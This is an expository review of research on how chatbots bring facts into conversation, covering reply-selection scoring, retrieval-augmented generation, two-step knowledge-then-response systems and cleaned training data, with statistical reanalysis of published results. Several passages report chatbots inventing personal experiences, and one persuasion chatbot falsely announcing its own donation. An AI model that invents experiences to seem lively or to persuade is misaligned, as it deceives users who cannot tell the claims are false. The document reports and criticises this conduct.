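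In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built the Blended Skill Talk dataset by asking pairs of crowd workers to be knowledgeable, be empathetic or talk about themselves "whenever appropriate". One worker in each pair also saw three suggested replies, each from a model trained for one of these skills, and could use, edit or ignore them. Other workers then labelled the messages in more than 700 of the conversations. Knowledge made up 20.5% of the labels, empathy 20.3%, personal background 43.7% and accounts of past situations 15.4%. The design influenced this mixture, because every speaker received two lines about an invented character and every conversation began with two lines from an existing dataset. Still, more than 70% of the conversations contained at least three of the four types.

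Smith and colleagues also compared eight chatbots, collecting at least 100 rated conversations for each. Raters were least interested in a long conversation with the one trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia, scoring it 2.6 out of 5. They didn't find it especially knowledgeable either, giving it 3.3 for knowledge compared with 3.4 for a chatbot trained on empathetic conversations, a difference well within the margin of error. The best chatbot, trained on all three single-skill datasets and then on the blended one, scored 3.7 for knowledge and 3.6 overall.

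Another comparison isolates the effect of timing. Smith and colleagues combined three specialist models, for knowledge, empathy and talk about oneself, in two ways. One chatbot picked a specialist at random for each reply and scored 2.7 overall. The other used a classifier to pick the specialist that suited the conversation, and scored 3.5. It also rated higher for knowledge, at 3.7 against 3.2, though both chatbots got their facts from the same specialist. Smith and colleagues suspect that talk about oneself can fit in almost anywhere, whereas knowledge and empathy have to suit the context.

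A model can also learn the wrong signal for when to bring in a fact. In the original training data, conversations about a character came with a character sketch, and knowledgeable conversations came with a topic label. A model trained on all the datasets together could therefore rely on the sketch or label and ignore the conversation. When it was tested on blended conversations, which always included a character sketch, it took 64.4% of its replies from the character dataset and 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. Smith and colleagues then added both a sketch and a topic to every training conversation, so that neither identified the type of conversation. The shares changed to 38.9% and 29.4%.

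Whether people want facts depends on why they are using a chatbot, and most users of today's large chatbots want help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically classified about a million messages sent from OpenAI's consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. It classed 49% of messages as asking, where the user wants information or advice, 40% as doing, where the user wants a piece of work such as an email, and 11% as expressing, where the user shares a view or a feeling and seeks neither information nor action. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

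Social uses of chatbots look more common if we count people instead of messages. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun or entertainment, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a limerick counts the same in the 25% as someone who plays with one every evening.

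This suggests that users of a general-purpose chatbot usually settle whether to include a fact by asking for something. "My puppy just ate some grapes, is that bad?" needs a quick factual answer. Judgement is needed for messages like "I just got a husky puppy", which resemble the 11%. Apprentices in Wizard of Wikipedia asked a question in only 13.9% of their messages, so a model trained on that dataset mostly learns to give facts to people who haven't asked for any. The person with the weak shower is a harder case because they hadn't asked a question but would probably have welcomed advice, and a fact about showerheads would have been fine.

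### How much to tell at once

People often name a thing before saying anything about it, to find out what the other person knows. In Paranjape and Manning's sample, speakers introduced something without details in 50% of the turns that contained specific knowledge, and gave details in 66%. A turn could do both, by giving details about one thing and only naming another. In 7% of the turns, speakers gave some details without the name, which let the listener supply it.

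Asking a question before offering a fact takes more turns but wastes less of the listener's time. A chatbot could ask a husky owner, "Have you had a husky before?" Someone on their third husky doesn't need to hear about fences, but someone who has only kept a pug does, and the question gives them a reason to listen.

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that talked to Amazon Alexa users. Its news feature was designed to be informative without overwhelming anybody. When the conversation touches on something in the news, the chatbot offers one headline, which a language model has rewritten as an ordinary sentence. If the user is interested, it gives a short summary and takes questions. Chirpy Cardinal came second of nine in its year of the Alexa Prize, with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5. But the news feature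 was one of many parts, so we can't tell from the rating how much the gradual telling contributed.

### Connecting the fact to what the other person said

In 1977 the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-author Haviland described a *given-new contract* between speakers, in which a speaker ties each remark to something the listener already knows (the given part) and adds something new. If a user has mentioned their husky puppy, "Has it started howling yet? Huskies howl more than they bark" follows the contract because the puppy is given and the howling is new. "The Siberian Husky is a medium-sized working sled dog" is on topic but doesn't follow the contract.

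When speakers in the telephone calls shared specific knowledge, they acknowledged the previous turn 70% of the time. Mostly they agreed or disagreed, mentioned a similar or different experience of their own, or made a short listening noise such as "uh huh". Some of the remaining turns needed no acknowledgement because they answered a question, which already shows that the speaker heard it.

After acknowledging, speakers have to introduce the new information. Nearly half the time they elaborated on the current topic, adding either to their own last remark or to the other person's. In about a quarter of the turns they moved to a new topic, linking it to the old one by a similarity or a contrast. When one speaker ended a list of favourite music with country, the other replied that they couldn't stand the "twangy stuff". As a last resort, speakers returned to the topic the researchers had suggested.

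Models were worst at acknowledging the previous turn. The ones Paranjape and Manning examined either ignored it or opened with phrases like "That's interesting" and "Yeah, I agree", which fit almost anywhere. The researchers suspected that the models could already produce better replies, but that the selection method was discarding them.

### Scoring the connection

To test this, they simplified the task. The model receives the last two turns of the conversation, *h*, and one fact, *k*, and must write a reply, *g*, that incorporates the fact. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people who had interesting facts available. The model then produced several replies for each conversation.

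The usual way to choose among them was by PMI, as Li and colleagues had done, except that here the input has two parts:

pmi(g; h, k) = log [ p(g | h, k) / p(g) ]

A reply can get a high score by copying the fact and ignoring the conversation, because the copied words are far likelier with the fact in view than without it. Paranjape and Manning therefore used pointwise conditional mutual information (PCMI), which subtracts whatever the fact alone explains:

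pcmi(g; h | k) = pmi(g; h, k) − pmi(g; k) = log [ p(g | h, k) / p(g | k) ]

The fraction on the right compares the probability of the reply given both the conversation and the fact with its probability given only the fact. If the conversation doesn't change the probability of the reply, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0.

In a worked example about Shakespeare, one reply copies the fact almost word for word. The other responds to the previous turn first, then leads into the fact.

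| | Copied reply | Bridging reply |
|---|---|---|
| PMI with conversation and fact | 150 | 87 |
| PMI with the fact alone | 146 | 73 |
| PCMI with the conversation, given the fact | 4 | 14 |
| PMI with the conversation alone | 18 | 18 |

The second row is the first minus the third. Choosing by PMI easily selects the copied reply, while choosing by PCMI selects the bridging one. The gap between the PCMI scores is larger than it looks because they are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the conversation makes the copied reply about 55 times more likely and the bridging reply about 1.2 million times more likely. The last row shows why measuring PMI with the conversation alone doesn't work. The conversation and the fact are both about Shakespeare, so even a pure copy looks relevant to what the other person said.

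Choosing the reply with the highest PCMI would create the opposite problem, a warm reply that leaves out the fact. The final method, Fused-PCMI, starts with the reply that has the highest PMI and replaces it only if its PCMI is 5 or below. The replacement must have a PCMI of 14 or above and a PMI in the top half of the candidates. Under these rules, the method switches to the bridging reply in the worked example. A developer who can see only the finished replies can't use the method directly, because it requires the model's probabilities and versions of the model that don't see the conversation or the fact.

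### Does a better connection make a better reply?

In each experiment, three crowd workers judged each of 100 pairs of replies, and the majority decided. They judged that the reply with the higher PCMI better acknowledged the previous turns in 74% of the pairs with a majority. They preferred the Fused-PCMI choice overall to the highest-PMI choice 60% of the time.

The 74% is the firmer result, since workers agreed moderately on it, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For overall quality, kappa was only 0.11. But for the 74% comparison, Paranjape and Manning had picked pairs with a large difference in PCMI and asked directly about acknowledgement. The two methods also chose different replies in only about 10% of conversations. If the preferences carry over, Fused-PCMI would improve about six conversations in a hundred, make four worse and leave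 ninety unchanged.

The printed examples also raise a worry about accuracy. In one, the fact is that until 1998 British politicians had to wear a top hat to make a point of order in the House of Commons. The highest-PMI reply states this correctly, but the Fused-PCMI reply places the rule "in 1998" and adds that it seems counterproductive. Another conversation is about a plan to fund a Mars colony with a reality show, and the fact is about a spacecraft lost there because of a mix-up between imperial and metric units. The Fused-PCMI reply responds to the reality show, then blames the loss on NASA's use of the metric system. Workers preferred the Fused-PCMI reply in both cases, although it was less accurate.

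In a third example, one speaker asks, "What kind of swimming did you do?" The highest-PMI reply doesn't answer the question and instead describes an event in which athletes swim with their hands and legs bound. The Fused-PCMI reply is "I went competitively but was having a tough time." Workers preferred this reply too. It follows the given-new contract, but it claims an experience the chatbot never had.

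Paranjape and Manning chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often accuracy suffers. The researchers did expect some errors, noting that a model that rewrites a fact to fit the conversation can introduce mistakes that a copying model avoids. They didn't ask workers to check the facts in any of their experiments. A developer who uses the method should check each fact again after the chatbot rewrites it.

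Responding first doesn't require PCMI. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, built a chatbot that asks people to donate to Save the Children. At each turn, one part of the system answers the user's question or responds to their comment, and another then continues the appeal. Users wrote 5.75 words per turn to it and 3.70 to a chatbot that only continued the appeal. The difference may have had other causes, since the first chatbot also wrote longer messages and used a stronger conversational model.

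Newer models are much more fluent, but they can still change the subject clumsily. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to chat with people about a topic such as fishing while finding out something unrelated, such as whether the user was particular about audio equipment. Each model had 50 conversations. Evaluators found at least one abrupt message in 78% of GPT-4o's conversations, 92% of Gemini's and 94% of Claude's. When people took the chatbot's place, the figure was 80%.

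The task was to extract information, and the questions had no natural connection to the topic, so these percentages don't predict how often a chatbot will introduce a fact abruptly. But chatbots that introduce facts probably fail in the same ways. Some messages jumped to the question without a lead-in. Others invented a strained link, made a reasonable link and then dwelt on the question for too long, or kept returning to it after the user had answered. People did no better than GPT-4o, which suggests that some pairs of topics can't be connected smoothly, and in that case it is best to leave the fact out.

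A second model could check each reply for abruptness before the user sees it, but it needs training first. GPT-4o without extra training caught only 26.5% of the messages the evaluators considered abrupt. After Sato and colleagues fine-tuned it on about half the conversations, it caught 87.4% of the abrupt messages in the other half.

### Facts told as experiences

In telephone conversations, people more often shared knowledge as an experience or an opinion than as a plain statement of fact. Someone who has been to Yellowstone, for example, will more often talk about their trip than say where the park is. Among turns containing specific knowledge, speakers presented it as an experience in 53%, an opinion in 34%, a factual statement in 25%, an answer in 16% and a question in 9%. A turn could fall into several categories.

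A chatbot that copies these habits has to invent experiences, such as the trip. In the 2018 conversations that Dinan and colleagues reprint, the retrieval chatbot with knowledge told one person that it usually made its toga from a bed sheet. It told another that it owned a Kindle and had once had a Nook, but preferred paper books. The people who wrote these lines in the training data were presumably telling the truth, or at least could have been, but the lines are false when the chatbot says them. This model had the best rating of the four, and some of its lead may have come from false personal remarks like these.

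Developers sometimes write prompts that lead a chatbot to invent personal experiences. Chirpy Cardinal's food feature gives a language model a fixed opening and lets it finish the sentence. One opening praises the user's choice of a hoagie, an American sandwich, and ends with "I especially love". The model completed it with "mine with a little cheese and bacon!" Chirpy Cardinal tells people at the start that it is a bot, so few of them would believe it had eaten a hoagie. This disclosure helps less when the invented experience supports a factual claim. "My husky got under our fence twice" sounds like evidence, and a husky owner may trust it more than a general statement.

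Chen and colleagues trained their donation chatbots on conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give, sometimes by announcing a donation of their own. When a user remarked that Save the Children was important because many developing countries couldn't protect children, the simpler chatbot replied, "I am going to donate a bit of my money to Save the Children." It had no money, and the user had no way of telling that the claim was false. The two-part chatbot gave a better reply to the same remark, but its list of tactics also included announcing a donation and telling personal stories.

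A chatbot can keep some of the liveliness without inventing a personal history. The question "Has it started howling yet?" conveys that huskies howl without claiming any past experience. An opinion such as "The digging is what I'd plan for first" can similarly convey that they dig. A chatbot can also report other people's experiences, but "Plenty of owners lose a husky under the fence" is a claim about owners and needs a source. None of these studies compared an invented experience with the same fact told in another way, so they don't show how much appeal a chatbot would lose if it stopped inventing experiences.

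### Offering a fact before telling it

A chatbot can ask whether a user wants to hear a fact instead of guessing. In *The Wizard of Curiosities*, Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) did this with an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and home repairs. They collected 1,351 fun facts by hand, averaging about 15 words because long sentences are hard to follow by ear. At the end of a step, the assistant asked whether the user would like to hear one. It never asked at the start of a conversation or during steps of 200 words or more, and if the user declined or ignored the offer, it didn't ask again.

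The researchers ran the assistant with and without this feature and analysed 1,036 conversations. People who accepted at least one fact gave an average rating of 3.94 out of 5, people who didn't accept any gave 3.55, and users without the feature gave 3.62. The headline improvement of 9.7% comes from comparing the first two groups, but as Vicente and colleagues acknowledge, people who say yes to a fun fact were probably enjoying themselves already.

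A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the feature, whether or not they accepted a fact. Weighted by the number of conversations, their average is 3.83, 0.21 above the group without the feature. That is about half the gap between accepters and the rest, and Vicente and colleagues report no significance test for it. Still, about 70% of users with the feature accepted a fact, and those who didn't want one lost only a few seconds.

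The same researchers had a language model write the fun facts and found that many were false. One false example was that the vibration of water molecules in a microwave is good for the body because it makes cells produce more energy. They judged generated facts too risky for an assistant that people rely on while cooking or using tools, so they kept to the hand-picked ones.

### Choosing the more interesting fact

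A search usually returns several relevant facts, and the most relevant may be one that everybody knows. *Enhancing Coherence and Interestingness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Onozeki and Inaba, 2025) gives the example of a person who likes cardigans because they help regulate temperature. Replying that cardigans open at the front would be relevant but dull. The fact that Coco Chanel helped to popularise them because tight-necked sweaters messed up her hair is more surprising, but it would be a strange answer to somebody who has just asked what colour of cardigan you like.

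Their method adds three steps to an existing chatbot and requires no further training. The first step keeps the facts that the chatbot already considers relevant. If the chatbot considers one fact far more relevant than the rest, this step keeps only that one, so a question with a single right answer still gets it. In the second step, GPT-4o rates each remaining fact five times as not trivia (0), trivia (1) or good trivia (2), and the facts are ranked by average score. The chatbot then writes a reply from the top fact. In the third step, GPT-4o checks whether the reply would derail the conversation. If it would, the chatbot tries the next fact, and if every fact fails, it replies without one.

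Crowd workers compared replies with and without the method on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. With one of the two underlying chatbots, on familiar topics, they found the method's replies more interesting in 53.0% of comparisons and less interesting in 40.7%. They also found them more coherent with the conversation in 51.7% and less coherent in 35.0%. With the other chatbot, on new topics, replies with and without the method were about equally interesting: the method's replies were preferred in 42.3% of comparisons and the others in 40.7%. The method's replies were sometimes less informative, partly because the third step can produce a reply with no fact.

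Removing one step at a time shows a trade-off between interest and coherence. Without the derailment check, GPT-4o rated the first chatbot's replies on familiar topics slightly more interesting (2.61 against 2.55 out of 5) but much less coherent (3.45 against 3.84). The interesting facts were evidently the ones most likely to derail the conversation. GPT-4o had helped to choose the facts in the replies it rated, so the crowd workers' preferences are better evidence of the overall gain.

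People hardly agree on what is interesting. When three workers scored the same facts for trivia value, their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.115). GPT-4o's scores correlated moderately with the workers' average, at 0.46, but an average can be a poor guide to any one user. The scale also rates unusual facts higher and gives 0 to anything ordinary or expected. A chatbot that ranked facts this way might well tell a husky's owner something strange about sled dogs and leave out that huskies are good at getting under fences, which the owner needs to know.

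## Grounding replies in sources, and what it costs

Choosing an interesting fact doesn't help if the chatbot gets it wrong. In one test conversation, a person said Thierry Henry was one of their all-time favourite footballers. A chatbot without access to sources agreed, then added, "He was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams." Henry is French and was born in 1977. A second chatbot, which used the same language model but could look things up in Wikipedia, replied "I love him too!" and gave the correct birth year and nationality.

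*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a chatbot that looks things up makes fewer mistakes, and whether it is less pleasant to talk to.

### From search to reply

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts with a searchable library. Shuster and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia split into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into an embedding, or list of numbers. When a message arrives, a second network turns the conversation so far into an embedding of the same length. To score each passage, the program multiplies the passage's embedding and the conversation's embedding entry by entry and adds up the results. It keeps the highest-scoring passages, usually five, and converts their scores into probabilities.

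The language model then reads the conversation together with each passage and predicts a reply. Five passages give five sets of predictions, and the program has to combine them. Write *z* for a passage and p(z | x) for its probability, with *x* and the y's standing for the conversation and the reply's tokens as before. The first method, RAG-Sequence, uses one passage at a time for the whole reply and averages at the end:

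p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The second, RAG-Token, averages the predictions afresh for every token, so one word can come from one passage and the next word from another:

p(y | x) = Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the husky's owner asks how big the puppy will get. The search returns a passage on huskies, which weigh up to 60 pounds, with probability 0.6, and one on malamutes, a larger sled dog that weighs up to 85 pounds, with probability 0.4. With either passage in view, the model names that passage's breed 90% of the time and gives that passage's weight 90% of the time. (These probabilities are invented.) The two methods then produce the four possible replies with these probabilities:

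| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies weigh up to 60 pounds (true) | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Malamutes weigh up to 85 pounds (true, wrong dog) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Huskies weigh up to 85 pounds (false) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Malamutes weigh up to 60 pounds (false) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

For the third row, RAG-Sequence gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token multiplies the probability of "huskies" (0.58) by that of "85" (0.42), which gives about 0.24. Mixing word by word makes the model much more likely to join half of one fact to half of another. A real model's predictions also depend on the words it has already written, so after "huskies" it would often avoid the malamute's weight, and the difference would be smaller.

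A third design, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), encodes the conversation with each passage separately, then uses all the encodings at once to write the reply. Training a FiD model doesn't improve its search, so Shuster and colleagues gave it a search component they had trained inside a RAG model and called the combination FiD-RAG.

Searching is harder in a conversation than for a single question. One person in the test data answers a remark about working huskies with "mine is just a pet", which is almost useless as a search query on its own. When Shuster and colleagues searched with only the latest message, RAG-Sequence got worse at predicting the human reply, with perplexity rising from 11.1 to 13.5. Even when they searched with the whole conversation, the sentence the human wizard had used appeared in the top five passages only about a third of the time. The replies were usually informative anyway,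 so other passages must often have worked just as well.

### Did accuracy cost engagement?

Researchers from the lab judged 100 replies from each model, all on topics absent from the training data. They could see the human's reply, the sentence it was based on and the retrieved passage closest to the model's wording. To rate engagingness, they answered whether the reply engaged them and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. They counted a reply as hallucinated if any of it was factually incorrect, whereas Dziri and colleagues use the term for anything the source doesn't support.

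The third column of the table below shows how much each model's engagingness differs from that of the chatbot without retrieval, in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. These figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Engaging | Difference (95% interval) | Some false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 85.5% | | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence, 5 passages | 71.2% | −14.3 (−25.5 to −3.1) | 9.6% |
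| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 77.4% | −8.1 (−18.8 to 2.6) | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 81.9% | −3.6 (−13.8 to 6.6) | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 78.0% | −7.5 (−18.2 to 3.2) | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 81.4% | −4.1 (−14.4 to 6.2) | 19.8% |

Grounding replies in retrieved text makes them much more accurate. How much less engaging it makes them is harder to judge. Shuster and colleagues conclude that "factuality does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability", and they attribute the slight drops in engagingness to models that stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

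Whether a gap between two percentages exceeds chance depends on its standard error. If each percentage comes from *n* replies, the standard error is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 replies per model, the standard error for RAG-Sequence is 5.7 points, so its 14.3-point loss is 2.5 standard errors and probably real. FiD-RAG with five passages lost 7.5 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors. By comparison, the 58.6-point fall in false content under RAG-Sequence is more than ten.

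Shuster and colleagues rated eight models with retrieval. A second of these, a variant that retrieves separately for the latest message, scored 73.0%, also significantly below the baseline. But with eight comparisons we should expect an occasional false alarm, and neither loss passes the stricter threshold of about 2.7 standard errors that allows for this. All eight models scored below the baseline, by 7.3 points on average. This is weaker evidence than eight independent losses would be, because every comparison uses the same 100 baseline replies, and a lucky set would make all the other models look worse. Pooling the eight gives a loss of about 1.9 standard errors.

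The ratings are therefore consistent with a loss of anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Shuster and colleagues were right that they hadn't shown a general loss, but their test was too small to rule one out. A developer would need roughly 400 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85.5% to 78.0%.

Shuster and colleagues also argue that engagingness held up because models with and without retrieval shared about as many words with the human replies. In their data, however, that overlap correlated with the engagingness ratings at only 0.1. Overlap with the wizard's source sentence, a measure called Knowledge F1, correlated with the ratings at −0.66, which suggests that replies closer to the source were less engaging. With only nine models, the second correlation falls just short of significance.

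Retrieving too many passages can make replies less accurate. When FiD-RAG went from 5 passages to 25, false content rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, a gap of 2.5 standard errors, while the rise in engagingness was well within chance. The invented husky example suggests why more passages could produce more mix-ups. However, the ratings don't establish whether mixing passages word by word causes the errors. RAG-Token made more errors than RAG-Sequence, but by only 1.5 standard errors, and FiD-RAG, which also combines passages, had the lowest error rate of all when given five.

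### Writing the fact first and the reply second

An ordinary retrieval model has to find the right fact in several passages and turn it into conversation in a single step. In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) split the job between two models and called the result Knowledge to Response, or K2R. The knowledge model reads the conversation and writes a relevant fact, which the response model uses along with the conversation to write the reply.

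One test conversation begins with "I just got a husky puppy". When the owner guessed that huskies are working dogs in the north, the knowledge model generated "Huskies are used in sled dog racing." The response model turned this into "Yes, they are used for sled racing."

In K2R, a developer can read, check or replace the intermediate fact. Adolphs and colleagues replaced one such fact with an invented claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks. The response model replied, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." This reply is false, although the supplied text fully supports it. K2R relies entirely on its first step for accuracy.

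The response model relies so heavily on the supplied fact because its training data always gave it the correct one. Adolphs and colleagues therefore added a confidence score to the model's input. For each training example, they drew a number *p* at random between 0 and 1 and, with probability 1 − *p*, swapped the correct fact for a wrong one. The input always included *p*, expressed as a whole number from 0 to 10. The model learns that at a score of 7 the supplied fact is right about 70% of the time, and at 0 it is almost always wrong. Developers can then set the score when the chatbot is in use.

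Turning the dial from 0 to 10 raised the word overlap between the reply and the supplied fact from 37.9 to 66.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. The version without a dial reached 76.4. Perplexity rose from 13.6 to 14.3 across the dial's range. The version without a dial was much worse at predicting human replies, with a perplexity of 17.9. Something outside the response model has to set the dial. It would be sensible to base the setting on how well the search went, though Adolphs and colleagues tested only fixed settings.

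They then used the questions from the earlier study to rate 100 replies per model:

| Model | Engaging | Some false content |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52% | 64% |
| Ordinary retrieval (RAG-Token) | 66% | 16% |
| K2R | 53% | 7% |

Compared with ordinary retrieval, K2R more than halved the false content but lowered engagingness by 13 points. With only 100 replies, both differences are borderline, at 2.0 standard errors for the gain in accuracy and 1.9 for the loss in engagingness. Raters judged only one version of K2R, so it is unclear whether a lower setting of the dial would recover some engagingness.

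The first two rows and the earlier study come from tests of the same language model, BART, on the same set of conversations. Without retrieval, it was 85.5% engaging in one study and 52% in the other. Retrieval lowered its engagingness by 8 points in the first study and raised it by 14 in the second, a difference of 2.5 standard errors between the two effects. The error rates were similar across the studies, at 68.2% and 64% without retrieval and 17.0% and 16% with it. Raters seem to agree much better about what is false than about what is engaging. Engagingness percentages from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared directly, and these two studies show no consistent sign that ordinary retrieval makes a chatbot duller.

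### When the fact is what the person wanted

Most messages in Wizard of Wikipedia don't ask for anything, so Adolphs and colleagues also tested K2R on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries such as "When did the Dallas Cowboys win their last playoff game?" For the knowledge step, they used a question-answering model that replies with just "2014". They kept the same response model, with no further training. K2R then replied, "The last time the Dallas Cowboys won a playoff game was in 2014."

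Crowd workers saw the end of a conversation on a related topic, then a question introduced with "By the way". They compared replies from two systems and chose which speaker was more knowledgeable, or which they would prefer for a long conversation. K2R beat the bare question-answering model 72 to 37 on knowledge and 83 to 41 on preference for a long conversation. It also beat ordinary retrieval on the same two measures, 86 to 26 and 89 to 35.

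The result on knowledge needs some care, because K2R got its facts from the question-answering model and could hardly be more accurate than it. That model gave the right answer 46.7% of the time. K2R's reply contained the right answer 39.0% of the time, or 46.3% when the program looked through more candidate replies for one that kept the answer. Some workers explained their choice with remarks such as "I prefer the longer reply", so a full sentence probably sounded more knowledgeable than a bare date.

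Workers also preferred the bare model, with its short answers such as "2014", for a long conversation. They chose it over the chatbot without retrieval in 79.7% of matches and over the one with ordinary retrieval in 62.5%. They may have found an abrupt answer more engaging than a chatty reply that didn't answer the question. Both of the other chatbots replied to the Dallas question with "I'm not sure, but I do know that", followed by an unrequested fact about the team.

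This largely explains why grounding seems to reduce engagement in some tests and not in others. A sourced fact makes the answer to the husky owner's question about grapes both more accurate and more welcome, but in a short reply to the news of the puppy it takes up room that could go to congratulations. The first step of a K2R system produces a piece of knowledge for both messages. To avoid this loss of engagement, a developer could allow that step to produce no fact when none is needed, much as Smith and colleagues used a classifier to choose a specialist model for each turn.

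### Steering a model, or cleaning what it learns from

Even when retrieval supplies the right text, a model may not stick to it. The audit by Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 62% of the human wizards' replies. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on such replies, its rate was even higher, at 81.2%, although they gave it the right sentence each time.

Dziri and colleagues suspect that sampling contributes to this, because a model may give the supported reply the highest probability and still pick another at random. Results from Shuster and colleagues are consistent with this. With one of their RAG models, overlap with the wizard's source sentence fell from 26.5 under beam search to 19.3 under a fairly free form of sampling. Sampling helps a chatbot avoid generic replies, but a developer who increases its randomness to make chat livelier should check the facts again.

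Control codes steer a model away from unwanted patterns in its training data. Rashkin and colleagues, whose steered model produced the insensitive reply to the redhead, labeled each training reply by whether it used the first person, whether the share of its words that came from the evidence was in the top, middle or bottom third, and whether an automatic classifier judged that the evidence implied it. See and colleagues used the same method, conditional training, to control specificity. When Rashkin's model writes its own replies, it always receives the strictest labels: no first person, high overlap with the evidence, and implied by the evidence.

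Three raters scored 100 replies per version from 1 to 5. With control codes, T5's faithfulness to the evidence rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. Rashkin and colleagues didn't ask whether the replies were engaging, but their examples suggest that the codes can make them less so. When a person in the test data said they had no sense of balance and found even a bicycle hard, GPT-2 with control codes answered, "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials."

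In a second method, the program generates up to ten replies, stopping when one passes all three checks. Combined with the codes, this method brought relevance back to 4.82 and kept faithfulness at 4.42. It recovered nearly all the lost relevance while keeping about three-quarters of the gain in faithfulness, which suggests that the loss came largely from the crudeness of the first method.

Two linguists were harsher about the codes when they judged replies from a steered GPT-2 for Dziri and colleagues. Unsupported content fell to 36.0%, but 42.0% of the replies were supported and uncooperative, meaning they didn't fit the conversation. Most of these copied large chunks of the evidence. Only 8.5% of the human replies were uncooperative. A rater who scores relevance from 1 to 5 may be more forgiving of a copied sentence on the right topic than a linguist who has to decide whether it fits the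 conversation.

The alternative is to repair the training data. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, had ten trained crowd workers edit Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They replaced unsupported statements with supported ones, in their own words, and admitted ignorance where the source had no answer. They also added content to replies that only said something like "That's nice." In one conversation, a person who was afraid of sharks asked, "Do you surf?", and the human wizard claimed to love surfing. In the edited reply, the bot says it can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes what surfers do.

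The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the source, compared with 20.9% of the originals. The cleaned training set is only about a third of the size of the original, yet a T5 model that learned from it did better on both counts:

| T5 fine-tuned on | Unsupported content | Engagingness (1 to 4) | Cooperativeness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
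| Original conversations | 55.8% | 1.72 | 2.97 |
| Cleaned conversations | 23.2% | 2.33 | 3.63 |
| Cleaned conversations, with contrastive training | 19.9% | 2.60 | 3.79 |

Contrastive training also shows the model unsupported replies and trains it to tell them from faithful ones. On 200 questions that the source couldn't answer, a model trained this way responded appropriately 83.2% of the time. A model trained on the original data, with a method for discarding the worst examples, did so 33.3% of the time.

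These results come closest to showing that accuracy and engagement can rise together, but raters scored engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. For the model trained on the original data, that excludes more than half its output, including any entertaining inventions like the wizard's love of surfing. The gain from 1.72 to 2.33 therefore means that training on cleaned data makes faithful replies more engaging. The raters did not compare those replies with entertaining but false ones.

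The benefit also varied with the kind of conversation. A model trained on the cleaned data learns to act as an informed partner to a curious learner. On Topical-Chat, where two people talk as equals, this model cut unsupported content from 71.4% to 41.0%, but it scored 2.20 for engagingness, against 2.56 for a model trained on Topical-Chat itself. On a set of conversations about films, engagingness rose from 1.57 to 2.14 according to the table of results, although the accompanying text describes a fall. The lower engagingness on Topical-Chat may come partly from using the model on an unfamiliar dataset. It would also be consistent with strict grounding reducing engagingness more when neither speaker has come to learn.

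### What has changed with current assistants

All these experiments used models with no more than a few billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Current assistants rarely get simple, well-documented facts wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in which an estimated 3% of the reference answers are wrong. In long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family makes false claims about 1% of the time, even without searching.

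Fan and colleagues built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the assistant has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then fetches the cited documents in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For code, a whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

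| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
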